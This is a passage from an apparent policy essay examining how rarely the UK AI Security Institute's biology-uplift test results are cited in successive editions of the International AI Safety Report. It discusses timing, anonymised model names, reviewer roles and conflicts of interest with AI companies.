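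The benefit was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not using the AI as well as they could have. AISI's study of written virology protocols also found a large benefit. Together, the studies suggest that in 2025 AI helped novices far more with answering questions and writing plans than with laboratory work.

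One explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, which a chatbot cannot easily pass on. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the Active Site participants' conversations with the models and found another explanation, which is that the models often gave wrong advice. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because better advice could remove part of the barrier without the novices becoming any more skilled.

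Some biosecurity researchers doubt that inexperience was ever much of a barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that it is a weak basis for security because the simplest forms of misuse need only foundational skills. The Active Site trial gives this view limited support. Only about nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks, five of them without AI.

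In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as high. No trial of similar size appears to have tested the models of late 2026.

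## Where AISI's findings enter the report

AISI's test results have almost no visible role in the Report's judgement on biological and chemical weapons. The January 2025 edition cites them once, without giving any AISI figure. The other editions do not mention AISI when they discuss how AI could help someone develop a weapon.

| Edition | AISI results by then | Use in the discussion of weapons |
|---|---|---|
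| Interim, May 2024 | First results, released the same month | None of the 26 works first cited there is from AISI or DSIT |
| Full, January 2025 | The May 2024 results, a joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a methods paper | One citation of the May 2024 results, without a figure |
| Key Update, October 2025 | Also a joint test of o1 | No mention of AISI by name |
| Second full, February 2026 | Also the *Trends Report* of December 2025 | No mention of AISI by name in the passages on weapons development and uplift |

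### The interim edition

AISI released its first results in May 2024, the same month Bengio published the interim edition. By then the Expert Advisory Panel had commented on a full draft, so the writers had little chance to use the results.

AISI's results would probably not have changed the report's verdict. They showed that several models could answer science questions about as well as experts, but the verdict depended on whether AI gives an attacker more help than the internet does, and AISI had not yet published a study of that.

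AISI also commented on the draft, so its staff could have told the writers about the results early, but nothing in the text suggests that they did. The interim edition calls the "publicly available research" insufficient, a category that would have excluded unpublished tests.

### One citation in January 2025

By January 2025, AISI's first results had been public for months. In a paragraph on gaps in the evidence, the *International AI Safety Report* cites AISI's publication of them as one of six works that "have explored AI's role in biological weapon development". OpenAI published two of the other five, and Google DeepMind, Anthropic and RAND published one each. The same sentence describes the field as young, with few standard tests. It cites the six works to show that people have studied the question, and includes none of their findings.

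Two of the six are not a second route for AISI's results into the text, though they could be mistaken for one. One is OpenAI's 2023 document on the safety of GPT-4, which came out before AISI existed. The other describes Google DeepMind's own tests for dangerous capabilities.

The section cites about 70 works. RAND's study appears three times, twice for its finding that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet. OpenAI's document on o1 appears seven times in the running text and is the source of nearly all the figures on what the newest language models can do.

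The edition also cites a DSIT document on AISI's approach to testing, but not in the section on weapons. The document is probably cited in the chapter on capabilities, because the reference list follows the order of first citation and the document appears between a test of abstract reasoning and METR's update on general capabilities.

One reason the International AI Safety Report makes so little use of AISI's results may be that AISI gave the models colours instead of names. The edition's chart of biology scores compares GPT-4o, released in May 2024, with o1, released in September, and nobody outside AISI and the developers could have placed "Purple" on it. The results were also out of date, because the section is largely about how much better o1 was than earlier models.

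The deadline of 5 December 2024 limited what else the writers could use. AISI and its American counterpart published their joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November. AISI's methods paper on laboratory protocols followed in early December, when the writers had almost finished. The section discusses neither publication. The joint test of o1 came out on 18 December. The Chair's note on late developments in the *International AI Safety Report* discusses o3 but does not mention this test.

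The report's most regrettable omission is AISI's methods paper. OpenAI had only compared o1's laboratory instructions with those of experts, whereas AISI checked whether a plan could work at all. AISI's approach would have helped readers see what OpenAI's figures did not show.

### The editions since

In the October 2025 Key Update, Bengio and colleagues discuss biological risk in four paragraphs and cite 16 works. They put an asterisk beside any work that an AI company published and any preprint with at least half of its authors at for-profit AI companies. Nine of the 16 works have an asterisk, including all five cited for the claim that AI could provide instructions, simplify procedures and help with laboratory errors.

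In the same update, the passage on cyber attacks opens with a forecast from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the centre's level of confidence, and cites it four times, so the writers were not avoiding British government sources. The centre had published a clear prediction they could quote. AISI did not publish its next broad set of biology scores until that December, in the *Trends Report*.

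The *Trends Report*, especially its study of written virology protocols, was directly relevant to the February 2026 edition, but Bengio and colleagues do not mention that study in their paragraph on uplift. They describe Anthropic's study and some older ones. They also mention a study, partly funded by an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, that had not yet reported results.

The edition's chart comparing model scores with expert scores uses only documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although AISI had made the same kind of comparison. If these passages cite AISI's work, they do so only through numbered references, without naming AISI in the text.

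Timing is again the most likely explanation. If the writers stopped about as long before publication as they had a year earlier, their deadline fell around December 2025, the month the *Trends Report* came out. They had to leave time for the panel, the advisers and the companies to comment on a complete draft. The *Trends Report* also did not name its models, so its scores would have been hard to add to a chart of named models.

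AISI is easier to find in other parts of the 2026 edition. In his foreword, for example, the British minister Kanishka Narayan names it among the institutions the UK is committed to strengthening.

### Comments, people and company documents

AISI's contact with the Report goes beyond being cited in it. AISI commented on the interim draft while a team at AISI was running the Secretariat, so AISI staff were handling comments from their own colleagues.

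Four other British organisations commented on that draft, and both full editions list them as civil society reviewers: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI. AISI is on neither list, but Geoffrey Irving, a senior scientist there, is one of seven people and organisations the January 2025 edition thanks for "support, comments and feedback". The edition does not give his employer or specify which chapters he read.

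The February 2026 edition lists about 70 informal reviewers, and Irving is not among them. The list doesn't give affiliations, so it could include other AISI staff.

AISI's staff can also influence the Report through work they did elsewhere. The interim edition distinguished wider access to expertise from more harmful weapons. It cited two sources for this distinction: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and a 2023 paper by J. B. Sandbrink, apparently the same Sandbrink who later co-wrote AISI's methods paper. Bengio and the writing group cited the 2023 paper three times. The paper predates AISI, so it is not an AISI finding, but it contributed more to the structure of the interim section than AISI's tests have to any edition.

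Stephen Casper, who has been in the writing group for all three main editions, is a more awkward case. Each edition lists him under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but a 2025 University of Oxford press release on *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtering biology out of training data, described him as being from AISI.

Casper may have held both posts, or worked at AISI only for a time. Nothing suggests that he wrote about weapons for the Report. None of the writers is listed as affiliated with AISI, but some could still have worked there. The interim edition noted that two of its senior advisers, Paul Christiano and Pascale Fung, had contributed before joining the US AI Safety Institute and Meta, respectively. A similar note for Casper would have been useful in 2026.

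The lists do not match writers to sections, so they provide no evidence that AISI's chemical and biological team drafted this one. The writing groups included biosecurity specialists from other organisations. Nicole Wheeler, then at the University of Birmingham, was a writer for the January 2025 edition, whose weapons section cites three works she co-wrote. She later moved to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder that the British government finances. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience joined the writing group for the 2026 edition.

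AISI may also have influenced the Report through AI developers. It gives developers detailed findings on their models, and they then decide which safeguards to use and publish documents explaining their decisions. The Report relies heavily on those documents. An AISI result could therefore affect a developer's decision and reach the Report under the developer's name. The Report's reference lists cannot show how often this happens, if it happens at all.

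### Is it a problem that the host is also a source?

AISI would gain standing if the Report treated its tests as authoritative, and could more easily justify its budget if the Report found the risk serious. Its staff in the Secretariat help to manage the drafts and comments. They could favour their colleagues' work without meaning to, for example by making sure that the writers saw an AISI paper in time.

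The main protection against AISI using its position to promote its own results is the rule that gives the independent writers full discretion over the content. Outsiders cannot watch that rule being applied, but they can check the references. If AISI were promoting its results, they should appear often, probably with figures. The January 2025 section cites AISI once among about 70 works, for a sentence that reports no result, which is strong evidence against such favouritism there.

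Judged by citations and contributions, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has had a larger visible role than AISI. The centre reviewed the draft, and the same section cites three of its works. In 2026 one of its staff was a writer, and the diagram of the stages of weapons development came from a paper the centre had published. Contributors to a scientific review are normally cited in it, since the people who know a small field best have usually written much of its literature.

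Citations are a poor guide to influence through comments, though, because a reviewer can persuade a writer to strengthen a sentence or drop a caveat without leaving a trace. It therefore helps to compare the Report's verdict with AISI's own. In December 2025, AISI reported that novices using a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Two months later, the Report called the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed". If AISI did press the writers to adopt its view, it had little success.

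The Report could still be more open about AISI's role. It marks works from AI companies with an asterisk but has no mark for works from AISI, which hosts its Secretariat. In the January 2025 edition, the AISI citation was only a number, so readers had to check the reference list to see whose work it was. A second symbol would solve this, and listing the informal reviewers' affiliations would show whether any were AISI staff.

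OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a more serious conflict of interest. They supply most of the test results on language models in these sections, which describe their own products, and they also comment on drafts. The companies have reasons to make their models look capable but also to make them look safe, so the direction of any bias is hard to predict.

AISI is one of the few organisations that can test the same models and does not sell them. Using more of AISI's work would make the Report more independent of the companies, although it would also rely more on its host. AISI would first have to name the models it tests and publish basic figures such as the number of participants. The next edition will be the first written with the *Trends Report* available from the start, but that report's scores will be more than a year old by then.
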